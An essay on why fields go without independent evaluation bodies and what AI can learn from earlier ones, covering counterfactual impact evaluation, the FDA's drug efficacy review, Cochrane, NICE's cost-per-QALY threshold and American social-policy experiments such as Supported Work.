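# Building independent evaluation institutions for AI: what earlier evidence bodies teach

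## What independent evaluation bodies do and why fields go without them

An independent evaluation body is an organisation that judges programmes, products or claims and does not answer to the people it judges. Some run experiments, while others pay researchers to run them or collect and grade existing studies. Medicine, social policy, development aid and education all ran large programmes for decades before they had many such bodies. Artificial intelligence (AI) also needs them, because companies and their customers publish claims that most readers cannot check.

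A developer claim is a statement by the builder of an AI model about what the model can do, how safe it is or how well its safeguards work. For example, a company might say that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A deployer claim is a statement by an organisation that uses or sells an AI product about the product's effects in practice. A hospital group might say, for instance, that AI software which checks prescriptions has cut its medication errors by a fifth.

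To believe the company, a reader would need to know which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were running, what it counted as help, who tried to get round the safeguards and for how long. A few days of attempts by novices support a much weaker claim than months of attempts by biologists. Verification means checking whether the evidence supports the stated claim, and much of the work is establishing exactly what the claim means. "Will not help" could mean that the model refuses plain requests, or that skilled attackers failed to extract anything useful, and a test made up of plain requests cannot support the second, stronger claim.

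The hospital's claim raises a different problem. Errors may well have fallen, but a reader still needs to know whether the software caused the drop.

### What would have happened otherwise

An impact evaluation estimates what difference a programme made. *When Will We Ever Learn?* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006), a report on the shortage of such studies in development aid, defines that difference as the gap between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. Evaluators call what would have happened without it the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual: a hospital, for example, cannot both use a piece of software and go without it in the same year. Evaluators therefore have to find a substitute.

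Suppose half the hospital group's wards received the software, and errors there fell from 50 per 1,000 prescriptions in the year before the purchase to 40 in the year after, which is the advertised fall of a fifth. Suppose also that errors in the other wards fell from 50 to 42 because the group hired more pharmacists that year. The wards with the software would probably have reached about 42 without it, so the software's effect is about 2 errors per 1,000. The before-and-after comparison gives 10 because it includes the effect of the extra pharmacists.

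A before-and-after comparison can also make an effective programme look like a failure. Savedoff and colleagues describe an American summer training programme for disadvantaged teenagers, who lost half a grade in reading ability while they took part. Similar teenagers who did not take part lost a full grade over the same summer, so the programme had halved the loss.

A comparison group can mislead too. If the ward managers who volunteered for the software were already the most careful, their wards would have done better anyway. *Use of Randomization in the Evaluation of Development Effectiveness* (Duflo and Kremer, 2003) calls such pre-existing differences selection bias, and notes that an evaluator who sees only the total gap between two groups usually cannot tell how much of it is bias. In one of its examples, a large primary education programme in India, officials chose districts with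 low female literacy but good prospects of quick success. Comparing achievement levels with those in other districts would probably make the programme look worse than it was, while comparing rates of improvement would probably make it look better. The programme also gathered data only in its own districts.

A randomised trial deals with selection bias by assigning people or places to a programme by lot. With enough wards in the draw, careful and careless managers end up in roughly equal numbers in each group, and any difference in results too large to be chance is the effect of the software. Where a lottery is impossible, statistical methods can sometimes correct for selection bias, but their failures are hard to spot. Duflo and Kremer report an exercise in which researchers made up laws and then looked for their effects using a common method, which compares trends between places with and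 without a policy. The method found a statistically significant effect for up to 45 per cent of the imaginary laws, when it should have done so for about 5 per cent.

Even a good trial's results may not hold in another setting. *It's All About MeE* (Pritchett, Samji and Hammer, 2013) cites a Kenyan scheme that reduced class sizes by hiring teachers on contract. Pupils learned more when a charity ran the scheme, but not when the education ministry ran the same design. Buyers of hospital software have the same worry about results from other hospitals.

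This is one reason for systematic reviews, which summarise all the studies on a question, finding and judging them by rules fixed in advance. The rules stop a reviewer from picking only the studies that support a preferred conclusion. Systematic reviews can also show how little reliable evidence a large literature contains. The International Labour Organization reviewed 127 studies of community health insurance and similar schemes. Savedoff and colleagues report that only two of them could separate the schemes' effects from other influences.

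Pre-registration applies the same discipline to a single study by having researchers publish their questions and methods before they know the results. Without it, the hospital group could count ten kinds of error and report only whichever one improved. If the software has no effect and each count has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent counts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A public register also records studies that were never published, which matters because favourable results are more likely to reach the journals.

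### Four kinds of independence

Good methods are of little use if the organisation being evaluated controls the evaluator. It can do this through money, appointments, access to information or editing of the report, and an evaluator may be independent in some of these respects but not others. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, collected examples from the heads of several evidence bodies at seminars in 2012 and drew on them for a set of design rules in *Evidence and Evaluation in Policy Making*.

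An evaluation body's financial independence depends on who pays for it and whether they can stop. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, had a ring-fenced budget so that the Treasury could not punish it with cuts. Independence also depends on who hires and dismisses the people in charge. A committee of Parliament had to confirm the office's leading appointments, so the Treasury, whose figures were at issue, did not have the final say.

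An evaluator also needs access to information. Even with its own money and a fearless director, it cannot test an AI model that the developer will not let it use, or examine safety results that the developer does not share.

Editorial control is the evaluator's right to decide what its report says and when it appears. An evaluated company may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from the public version. A right that covers only instructions for making a weapon barely limits the evaluator, but if it covers anything the company considers commercially sensitive, the company can hide a bad result. The Netherlands had a milder limit. Its Central Planning Bureau assesses the policies of the government and its opponents, but it published an assessment requested by an opposition party only if the party made use of it.

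The Dutch bureau was part of the economics ministry, and the cabinet appointed its director as a civil servant. Yet Robert Chote, who then ran the Office for Budget Responsibility, thought it had one of the greatest reputations for independence of any watchdog, and perhaps the least formal independence. Rutter credits that reputation to a record going back to the 1940s and to long-serving directors. She concludes that new bodies, which have no such record, need more formal protection while they build one. The same would apply to an AI evaluator set up in the 2020s.

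### A study that no one will pay for alone

Such bodies came late partly because many organisations can benefit from a study that only one of them pays for. Suppose ten aid agencies run the same teacher-training programme, a sound study of it would cost £2 million, and the findings would let each agency spend its money better, a gain worth £500,000 to each. An agency that paid for the study alone would lose £1.5 million. If all ten split the bill, each would pay £200,000 and end up £300,000 better off. But an agency that stays out while the other nine pay gets the full £500,000 for nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the rest, and the study may never happen.

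Economists call evaluation findings a public good, because one person's use doesn't use them up and anyone can have them once they are published. Savedoff and colleagues add that they are not a pure public good, because a study is most informative for the agency whose programme it covers. Some agencies therefore do pay for studies, but for fewer than the total benefits would justify. Staff incentives make the shortage worse. According to an article in Boston Review, people at the World Bank, education ministries and USAID, the American aid agency, are rewarded for getting programmes up and running. For a long time, performance was judged mainly by the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent.

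A common fund would solve this problem if it were the only one, but it helps much less when an organisation would rather not know what an evaluation would find.

### Why advocates avoid tests

*It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) models that preference. In the model, an advocate believes in a programme and wants the largest possible budget for it, but needs support from people with different standards. Core supporters will back the programme on thin evidence, because they care about the cause or have a contract to deliver it. A broad middle group, roughly the taxpaying public, will back it if they believe it does enough good. Hard-headed sceptics, such as economists, will accept only a rigorous trial as evidence. The advocate has limited money and must choose between a trial and a pilot project followed by publicity. People then judge how well the programme works, and the budget depends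 on their support.

Suppose that of 100 voters, 20 are core supporters of a programme, 60 are in the middle and 20 are sceptics. Publicity wins over the core and the middle, for 80 votes. A trial wins all 100 if it finds a large effect, but only the 20 core supporters if it finds a small one. If *p* is the chance of a large effect, a trial brings 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) votes on average, which is more than 80 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. An advocate who is honest and fairly confident in the programme, putting the chance of a large effect at 70 per cent, still does better by avoiding the trial.

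Suppose instead that the public is harder to persuade, and publicity wins over only 20 of the 60 people in the middle, so that it brings 40 votes. A trial is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one quarter. In this model, advocates are therefore more likely to run a trial when the public is skeptical of their claims.

Pritchett also describes how advocates of different causes protect one another. Anyone who leaks a rival's bad result can expect rivals to do the same later, so they all tend to keep quiet and agree that the field as a whole needs more money.

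The model and the public-good argument both predict that rigorous studies will be scarce, so scarcity alone cannot show that the model is right. Agencies' behaviour when a test threatens them is better evidence. Savedoff and colleagues say that organisations can end up pressing researchers to soften unfavourable findings, or suppressing the results. Pritchett and colleagues note that enthusiasm for evaluation fades when an agency sees the evaluator as a tool for cutting its budget. They also mention a rival explanation, that the advocates of trials are academics who want money to write papers.

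Duflo and Kremer offer an explanation for why fields go without evaluation even when policymakers know that advocates exaggerate. Advocates have many estimates to choose from and show policymakers the most flattering one. Policymakers discount every claim in response, so a claimed return of 100 per cent might count as 10. If an honest trial finds a return of 25 per cent, policymakers who cannot tell a good study from a bad one discount that too, and it already looks weak next to a rival's 100 per cent. Even the advocate of a good programme therefore gains little from testing it.

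The two accounts call for different remedies. If the trouble is that policymakers cannot judge quality, a trusted body that grades studies would help a great deal by itself, because an honest 25 would then beat a discounted 10. Pritchett's advocates would avoid such a body, so whoever controls their funding would have to make evaluation a condition of receiving it. An AI company with a model to sell is much like these advocates, since it usually holds the early results and decides which to publish.

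### Supply and demand

Rutter's seminars framed the same difficulty as one of supply and demand. Supply is weak when studies are missing, late or unusable, and demand is weak when decision-makers do not ask for evidence or do not act on it. British reformers had long worked on supply. According to one of its authors, a Cabinet Office report from 2000 gave eleven chapters to improving the supply of evidence and one to the demand for it, on the assumption that supply would create its own demand.

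Participants in the seminars made many complaints about the supply of evidence. A senior civil servant said that his department had spent billions on research that seemed to be "answering yesterday's question tomorrow". Most participants still thought weak demand was the larger obstacle. Ministers move on before results arrive, some policies express values that no trial can settle, and sometimes the evidence favours a decision that could lose a politician the next election, such as closing a local hospital. These were the opinions of invited speakers and their audiences, and nobody measured which obstacle was larger.

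*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a Japanese field experiment that tested whether financial and charitable incentives would make 808 people walk more. Financial incentives added about 1,000 steps a day. Charitable incentives added none, and the estimate was precise enough that chance is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers then surveyed 2,400 local government officials and company employees, who greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives. When asked to choose between policies, policymakers considered other outcomes as well as extra steps. Better evidence might therefore correct officials' forecasts and still leave some of them in favour of the charitable scheme.

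An evaluation body needs credibility, lasting funding and influence, and it can have one without the others. It is credible if people with opposing interests accept its findings. Its funding has to continue after those findings have disappointed somebody powerful. It has influence if its work changes decisions. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, whose staff of eleven review evidence for the state's legislators, was winning more commissions even as budgets fell. Its director, Steve Aos, told Rutter's institute that legislators sought its advice on roughly a third of the relevant proposals, which he considered a good score.

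## How medicine came to check claims about drugs and treatments, from 1962

In Pritchett's account, advocates avoid tests unless someone with power over their money insists on one. Congress has insisted on one in American medicine since 1962, by requiring any company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, that the drug works. Before then the agency could demand proof only of safety, a power it had gained in 1938.

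Congress passed each law after a disaster. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, and Congress passed the safety requirement the next year. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry's prices and practices. Tobbell recounts in *Allied Against Reform* that his reform bill had almost no chance of passing until the summer of 1962, when news came that thalidomide, taken during pregnancy, had left thousands of European babies with severely shortened limbs. Congress passed the bill that October. It also dealt with whether drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety.

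The hearings had shown why doctors could not judge claims about drugs for themselves. *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (Waxman, 2003) describes a psychiatrist who looked up all seven references in a typical drug advertisement. Two were unpublished papers, three were private communications with the company, and the advertisement misrepresented the other two. Companies rarely ran adequate tests when nobody required them. Officials could act against false advertising once a drug was on sale, but cases took up to nine years, and by then the company had often switched to another misleading claim.

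The new law required "substantial evidence", which it defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA later specified that a study needed a written plan, a sound way of choosing patients, steps to reduce bias and a comparison with a control group. Reports of individual cases did not count as substantial evidence.

### Sixteen thousand claims

The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 of these, from 237 companies, were still on sale. The agency was already struggling to keep up with new applications, so in June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of leading scientists that advises the government, to review the older drugs.

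The academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into thirty panels of six, each covering one field of treatment. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, a guide to the study's archive, the panels drew on submissions from the drugs' manufacturers, answers to follow-up questions, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They ran no trials of their own. Because a drug may work for one illness and fail for another, they graded each claim separately. There were six grades: effective, probably effective, possibly effective, ineffective, ineffective as a fixed combination, and "effective but", meaning effective with a reservation.

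Some companies had little evidence to submit. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, which sold Lutrexin for premature labour, miscarriage and period pain, sent a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel found the company's claims for the drug inappropriate or unwarranted without better documentation.

The study's results look much worse when counted by claim than by drug. The panels rated only about 7 per cent of the drugs ineffective outright, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). Most received middling or mixed grades. But the U.S. Supreme Court reported in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) that 70 per cent of some 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. Waxman puts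 the share of unsupported claims at over 80 per cent. The 70 and 80 per cent figures may reflect different ways of counting the middle grades.

Some unsupported claims may have been true, because many of the drugs had never had a good trial. An FDA regulation records the academy's view that the quality of the evidence was poor. The agency also had to decide what to do with drugs given the middle grades, since a drug is either on sale or not. The academy's archive includes material on a 1971 meeting to clarify what "effective but" meant, and on the re-evaluation of drugs that had received that grade.

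The FDA's final decisions removed a far larger share of drugs than the panels' 7 per cent. Waxman reports that by 1984 the agency had found that 1,099 of 3,443 drugs, nearly a third, could not be shown to work for any use, and they had to leave the market. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reproduces the FDA's count of about 2,225 drugs with at least one effective use.

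### Getting the failures off the market

The panels finished in about three years, but acting on their findings took decades. The case of Panalba shows why. Upjohn made Panalba, a mixture of two antibiotics that brought in 12 per cent of the company's gross income in the United States. All thirty members of the five panels on drugs for infections concluded that fixed mixtures like this one worked no better than their ingredients used separately, and should be taken off the market.

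*FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) describes the fight that followed. The FDA gave Upjohn and another company an extra 120 days to find evidence. They used the time to solicit almost 3,500 letters from doctors, some of which repeated phrases the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position. Then, in March 1969, an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier that the company should have handed over years before. In one trial of 50 pneumonia patients, where neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which drug, Panalba did no better than one of its two ingredients alone. Upjohn replied that nobody could draw valid conclusions from the studies.

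Upjohn's local congressman arranged a meeting with Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA. On 9 May the agency learned that Finch wanted a hearing, with Panalba staying on sale in the meantime. Finch reversed the order that afternoon, soon after learning that a congressional subcommittee would see the relevant files. Upjohn went to court, and a federal judge in its home city let sales continue, partly because the FDA would not name the panel members. The academy had insisted on secrecy to protect them from commercial pressure, but the secrecy let Upjohn's lawyer call them "faceless judges". The academy published all 180 names that July. Upjohn lost on appeal in 1970, and Panalba left the market.

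Manufacturers fought the rules of evidence as well. A court threw out the FDA's first version because the agency had not invited comments, so it issued the rules again in 1970. Three years later the Supreme Court held that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if the maker had no controlled study to offer. A hearing for every doubtful product, the judges reasoned, would have made the task impossible. The FDA could also apply one finding to all copies of a drug, of which there were about five for each approved original. Doctors' testimonials could not save a product, since the "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". (Hynson itself won a hearing, because most of the judges thought its evidence on Lutrexin good enough to deserve one.)

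Even so, drugs stayed on sale while their cases were open, which gave makers a reason to prolong them. The American Public Health Association sued over the delays, and in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972) a federal judge ordered the FDA to speed up. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page lists a final decision dated 27 May 2026, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen, and five proceedings that remain open. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Less-Than-Effective Drugs in the Medicare Part D Program* found that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, accepted records of $43.3 million in costs for such drugs in 2006 and 2007. That was a tiny share of the programme's $115 billion, but under its rules it should not have covered any of them.

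The Drug Efficacy Study is the closest precedent for checking a whole industry's claims in bulk. It worked because the law put the burden of proof on the makers and the academy supplied enough experts to read what the makers sent. Schwartz (2016), in *Fifty Years of Expert Advice*, traces the FDA's routine use of outside panels back to the study.

### Archie Cochrane's complaint

Drug laws did not apply to the rest of medicine. Surgeons needed no licence to perform a new operation, and few new operations were tested. *Current Assessment Activities*, a chapter of a 1978 report to the US Congress, reported that the National Institutes of Health supported 755 clinical trials in 1975, of which only 25 evaluated surgery. The institutes also generally did not bring together the results of their trials.

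In Britain the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane had made a similar complaint in *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972). He argued that the National Health Service (NHS) spent heavily on treatments that nobody had properly tested, and that it should use randomised trials to find out which ones worked. His memoir describes a trial that compared hospital coronary units with care at home after a heart attack. Early results showed slightly more deaths in hospital, though chance could explain the gap. Cochrane showed a group of cardiologists the figures with the columns swapped, so that home care looked worse. They told him to stop the trial at once, but when he revealed the true figures, none of them called for closing the coronary units.

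By 1979 he was also complaining that his profession had no regularly updated summary, organised by specialty, of all the relevant trials. Iain Chalmers, who directed a research unit in Oxford on pregnancy and birth, was already building one for his own field. He and his colleagues searched journals by hand and wrote to researchers to find unpublished trials. They put the trials into a register and summarised them in a two-volume book in 1989.

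One of the treatments they covered was a short, cheap course of steroids for women about to give birth early. The first trial reported good results in 1972, and others followed. Together, they showed that the steroids cut the odds of the baby dying by 30 to 50 per cent. Without a summary of the trials, most obstetricians had not realised this, and babies died as a result. Each obstetrician had seen at most a few of the trials, several of which were too small to be convincing alone.

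The NHS paid for Chalmers to open the Cochrane Centre in Oxford in 1992, to do the same for all of health care. The work was too large for one centre, so in 1993 he and colleagues from several countries founded the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network now called Cochrane. Small editorial teams, each covering an area such as stroke or pregnancy, recruited authors, most of them unpaid, and checked their work.

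### How a Cochrane review works

A review starts with a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, and the outcomes used to judge it. The reviewers publish a protocol setting out their methods, then search databases, trial registers and other sources for every eligible study, published or not. Two people separately decide which studies qualify and check each for bias. They ask, for instance, whether doctors could have guessed who would get the treatment, and whether many patients dropped out.

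If the studies are similar enough, the authors combine them in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to precise results. Suppose a small trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 4, and a larger trial finds a drop of 3 points, with a standard error of 2. A common method weights each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error, here 1/16 and 1/4, so the larger trial counts four times as much. The combined estimate is (8 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5, or 4 points. The authors then rate their certainty in the result from high to very low. Cochrane publishes the review after outside experts have commented on it, and the authors are supposed to update it when new trials could change the answer.

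Statistical methods cannot make up for missing trials. In 2009, Cochrane reviewers could not check an influential claim that Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled for a pandemic, reduced complications. The claim rested largely on unpublished trials run by the maker, Roche. Cochrane had independent reviewers and sound methods, but no power to make a company hand over data. Roche released the full reports only after more than three years and a public campaign by the BMJ, a medical journal. A 2014 review of those reports found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. By then, Britain had spent more than £400 million on the drug.

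Cochrane does not let companies with a financial interest in a treatment pay for a review of it. Since 2020 it has also required at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last named, to be free of relevant financial conflicts. These rules protect its credibility but exclude funding from the industry with the most money to spend on such work, leaving Cochrane dependent on governments, charities and subscriptions to its library.

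Britain was an unusually generous supporter of Cochrane. Its National Institute for Health and Care Research paid the core costs of about twenty of the editorial groups, whose reviews doctors everywhere could use. In 2021 it announced that this funding would end in March 2023, and moved money to teams that competed for contracts to write reviews. Some groups closed or merged, and Cochrane's UK centre, the successor to the one Chalmers had opened, closed in 2024. Competitive contracts can fund new reviews but are less suited to keeping hundreds of old ones up to date. Other countries had relied on a service that Britain largely paid for, and none replaced the lost funding.

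### How NICE reaches a decision

Cochrane reports what the evidence shows and leaves the decision to others. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the British government set up in 1999, tells the NHS in England what to buy. Before then, each health authority made its own choices, so whether patients could get a drug depended on where they lived.

When NICE appraises a medicine, it first decides which patients the appraisal will cover and what the medicine will be compared with. The company submits its trials and an economic model. An outside academic group then checks both, and often reruns the model with less favourable assumptions. A committee hears from the company, specialists and patients before deciding. Its members are mostly NHS clinicians, academics and lay people, and none are NICE employees.

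The committee needs one measure for very different benefits, so it uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live for 2 years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 1.2 QALYs. On a new drug they live for 2.5 years at 0.68, which makes 1.7. The new drug costs £24,000 per patient and the old one £8,000. The NHS would therefore pay an extra £16,000 for an extra 0.5 QALYs, or £32,000 per QALY. (NICE also gives less weight to costs and benefits in later years, which this example ignores.)

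For most of its history, NICE usually accepted medicines that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000 it looked for further reasons, such as strong evidence or benefits the calculation missed, and above £30,000 it needed a still stronger case. It now gives extra weight to benefits for people with severe illnesses. The threshold exists because money spent on a new drug cannot also pay for nurses or hip operations. NICE would probably have rejected the drug in the example, at £32,000 per QALY, unless its maker cut the price, as companies often do.

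If the committee's draft is unfavourable, NICE normally publishes it for comment, and the committee meets again to consider the replies. The company and other official participants, such as patient groups, can then appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion given the evidence. They cannot appeal merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. The courts can also intervene. The drug company Eisai took NICE to court, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by withholding a working copy of the economic model from the company. Sharing drafts and models slows decisions, but it lets the losing side look for mistakes.

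NICE faced its first big test within months, when it advised NHS doctors in October 1999 not to prescribe Relenza, a new flu drug from Glaxo Wellcome, that winter. Trials suggested that Relenza shortened the illness by about a day, but they included few elderly or chronically ill people, who are most at risk from flu. The company's chairman, Richard Sykes, protested to ministers and warned that drug companies might move their investment out of Britain. The health secretary, Frank Dobson, backed NICE. A year later, NICE cited new data and recommended Relenza for high-risk adults when flu was circulating, though some critics suspected it had given in to pressure.

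At that stage the NHS could ignore NICE's advice. Since 2002 it has had a legal duty to fund medicines that NICE recommends in these appraisals, normally within three months. Few evidence bodies have comparable power. The duty also means that companies have a great deal to gain from a favourable decision or a change in the rules NICE uses to decide.

### The threshold and the trade deal

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, the first formal increase in NICE's history. The increase was part of a trade deal. Mondaq's *US-UK pharmaceutical pricing deal* says that Britain would pay more for new medicines and take smaller rebates from their makers, and in return the United States would keep tariffs on British medicines at zero for three years. The new threshold is in force, and NICE has applied it to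 appraisals already under way. The £32,000 drug would now fall within the range.

The government said the deal would secure patients' access to medicines and make companies more confident about investing in Britain. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, defended the government's role, saying it is right that government "decides on the level of health spend" in a tax-funded health service (NICE, 2025).

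Critics asked what the NHS would give up in exchange. "The maths suggests that we will be losing more than we gain", one told The Pharmaceutical Journal for *NICE medicines thresholds*. In the best-known version of that calculation, health economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If that is still roughly right, the £16,000 that buys half a QALY through the new drug would buy about 1.2 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, and the old threshold was already too high.

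The industry's trade association, the ABPI, accepts that the money has other uses, but replies in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that critics overlook the wider economy. The Office of Health Economics' *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* welcomes the higher threshold but calls for a more transparent and systematic way of setting it in future.

Nobody knows exactly what the higher threshold will cost. Pulse's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines* reports an estimate of £3 billion a year for the whole deal. Barham's *Changes to UK's VPAG* cites the industry's figure of about £1 billion in extra spending from 2026 to 2028.

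NICE lost some independence, though ministers did not overrule a committee on any particular medicine, and outside academics still check each company's evidence. Roberts is right that elected politicians should decide how much to spend on health. But the threshold is partly a matter of fact, because it should reflect how much health the NHS could produce with the same money, and no new finding about that prompted the change. The government raised the threshold to protect exports, and the companies whose products NICE judges stood to gain. In 1999 a minister resisted one company's threat to leave, but this time ministers gave way to a foreign government's tariff threat, which put a whole industry's exports at risk. The tariff guarantee lasts only three years, so the threshold could be renegotiated when it runs out.

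## How American social programmes came to be tested by experiment, 1968 to 2002

Unlike a new drug, a job-training scheme can be launched without proof that it works. The use of randomised trials in American social policy began instead with officials who could not get their plan adopted. In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's campaign against poverty, proposed a guaranteed income for the poor at an estimated cost of $4.7 billion. Johnson turned it down. The Vietnam War was absorbing the money, and many people feared that workers would quit their jobs if the government guaranteed their incomes.

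The plan was a negative income tax, under which a family with no earnings receives a fixed sum that shrinks as it earns more. If the sum is $4,000 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a family earning $3,000 receives $2,500, for a total income of $5,500, and the payments stop once it earns $8,000. Nobody knew how much less people would work under such a scheme, because existing benefits did not cover most able-bodied men.

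The agency paid for an experiment to get "hard evidence" after failing to persuade the president, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978). This fits Pritchett's model, in which advocates choose a trial when publicity has not won enough support.

The first of four experiments with a guaranteed income began in New Jersey in 1968, and the other three followed in other parts of the country. Researchers randomly assigned some families to receive the guarantee and others to a control group. *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts about 8,750 families and a total cost of $110 million, less than a third of it in payments to families. When the guarantee was near the poverty line and payments fell by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income, husbands worked about 6 per cent fewer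 hours, wives 20 per cent fewer and single mothers 15 per cent fewer. For wives, this was a drop of only two and a half hours a week, because few of them worked long hours to begin with.

These answers had little effect on policy. President Nixon proposed his own guaranteed income in 1969, before any reliable results existed, and the Senate rejected it. In 1970 the antipoverty agency released early New Jersey figures to support his bill, but later findings disproved them. Officials were then too slow to disclose a finding from the Seattle and Denver experiment. Its researchers reported in 1976 that a guaranteed income seemed to increase family break-ups, and interim results put the increase at about 44 per cent. The welfare department did not mention this at a congressional hearing until February 1978, although President Carter's welfare bill, then before Congress, was supposed to keep families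 together. GAO blamed poor management and found no deliberate concealment. At a Boston Fed conference in 1986, researchers who had reworked the data found no consistent support for the result, but opponents had already used it often. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) notes that Canada's government cancelled a similar experiment before researchers had analysed most of the data.

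### A lottery for jobs

The income experiments showed that researchers could randomly assign who received cheques, but few people thought they could do the same for a programme that other people ran. Staff at a charity for former prisoners would have to use a lottery to turn away applicants they wanted to help. Gueron (2015), in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, recalls critics comparing this to asking a doctor to withhold a known cure. Administrators feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and prominent economists said that statistical methods could correct for selection bias without a lottery.

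MDRC, originally the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation, did most to prove the doubters wrong. Judith Gueron, who was its research director and then its president, says she is not an impartial observer. MDRC began in 1974, when the Ford Foundation and six federal agencies wanted to test a job programme called Supported Work in several cities and needed someone to manage it. Mitchell Sviridoff, the Ford official behind the project, had in mind a pilot with some respectable research attached. Two economists on the project's advisory committee, Robert Solow and Robert Lampman, insisted on random assignment because they expected small effects that a weaker design would miss.

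MDRC managed both the programme and its evaluation, so it was not fully independent of what it was judging. But it gave the analysis of the programme's effects to outside researchers, some of whom had worked on the income experiments.

Local organisations received millions of dollars to run Supported Work, on condition that they used the lottery. MDRC also argued that a draw was fairer than letting staff pick favourites, because the programme was new, nobody was losing a benefit they already had, and there were more applicants than places. Complaints soon faded. Gueron said on *The Work Goes On* (2025), a podcast from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, that Supported Work was the first time random assignment had moved out of researchers' control and into operating social programmes.

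The trial covered 6,616 people at ten sites, from four groups who struggled to find work: single mothers who had been on welfare for years, former drug addicts, former offenders and young people who had dropped out of school. Those who won a place in the draw got a job for 9 to 18 months, depending on the site and the group. They worked in crews of three to five, at a petrol station or a printing shop for example, and often met a counsellor. They earned less than they would have in a regular job, but their pay rose if they performed well. Interviewers spoke to those who won a place and those who did not every nine months, for up to three years. The table shows the share who had a job at some point between the nineteenth and twenty-seventh months after the draw.

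| Group | Offered Supported Work (%) | Control group (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mothers on welfare | 49.1 | 40.6 | 8.5 |
| Former addicts | 56.5 | 53.0 | 3.5 |
| Former offenders | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

Only the difference for single mothers was statistically significant. The young dropouts found jobs just as often without the programme. An official who looked only at the first column would have concluded that the programme worked best for the dropouts and worst for the mothers. The planners had also expected the mothers to benefit least, because they had children to look after and would lose benefits if they worked.

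Experts accepted the findings, which MDRC published in 1980, but governments did little with them. Supported Work was expensive, the states had no stake in a programme that foundations and federal officials had designed, and Ronald Reagan's election that year ended federal interest.

### LaLonde's test

The trial also gave economists a way to check the statistical methods that many of them preferred to random assignment. According to the trial, the programme had raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, worked out what an economist would have concluded without the control group. He compared the same trainees with people from two national surveys, using the standard adjustments of the time.

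Men in one of the surveys had earned about $19,000 in 1975, while the trainees had earned $3,000. A raw comparison of the two groups suggested that the programme had cut men's later earnings by $15,578. Adjusting for age, schooling and race reduced the apparent loss to $8,067, and adding past earnings and all other recorded data reduced it to $1,228. With the other survey, the fullest adjustment still gave an apparent loss of $805. For women, the fullest adjustments gave apparent gains of $2,097 with one survey and $1,041 with the other. An official relying on these figures might have closed the programme to men and greatly overestimated how much it would help women.

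Economists could object that they would never have trusted a comparison between such different people, so LaLonde tried a closer match, 118 women who had been on welfare in 1975 and out of work the next year. Their earnings before the programme were within $77 of the trainees', so they passed the usual check. Comparing the trainees with these women put the programme's effect at around $3,000, about three and a half times the trial's estimate. A more elaborate method, which also modelled who joined the programme, generally came closer to the trial's results, but its estimates of the effect on men ranged from a loss of $1,333 to a gain of $213.

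The trial's figure for men was imprecise. Its standard error was $476, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from about zero to $1,800. That uncertainty is too small to explain errors of many thousands of dollars in the other estimates, and the trial's figure for women was more precise.

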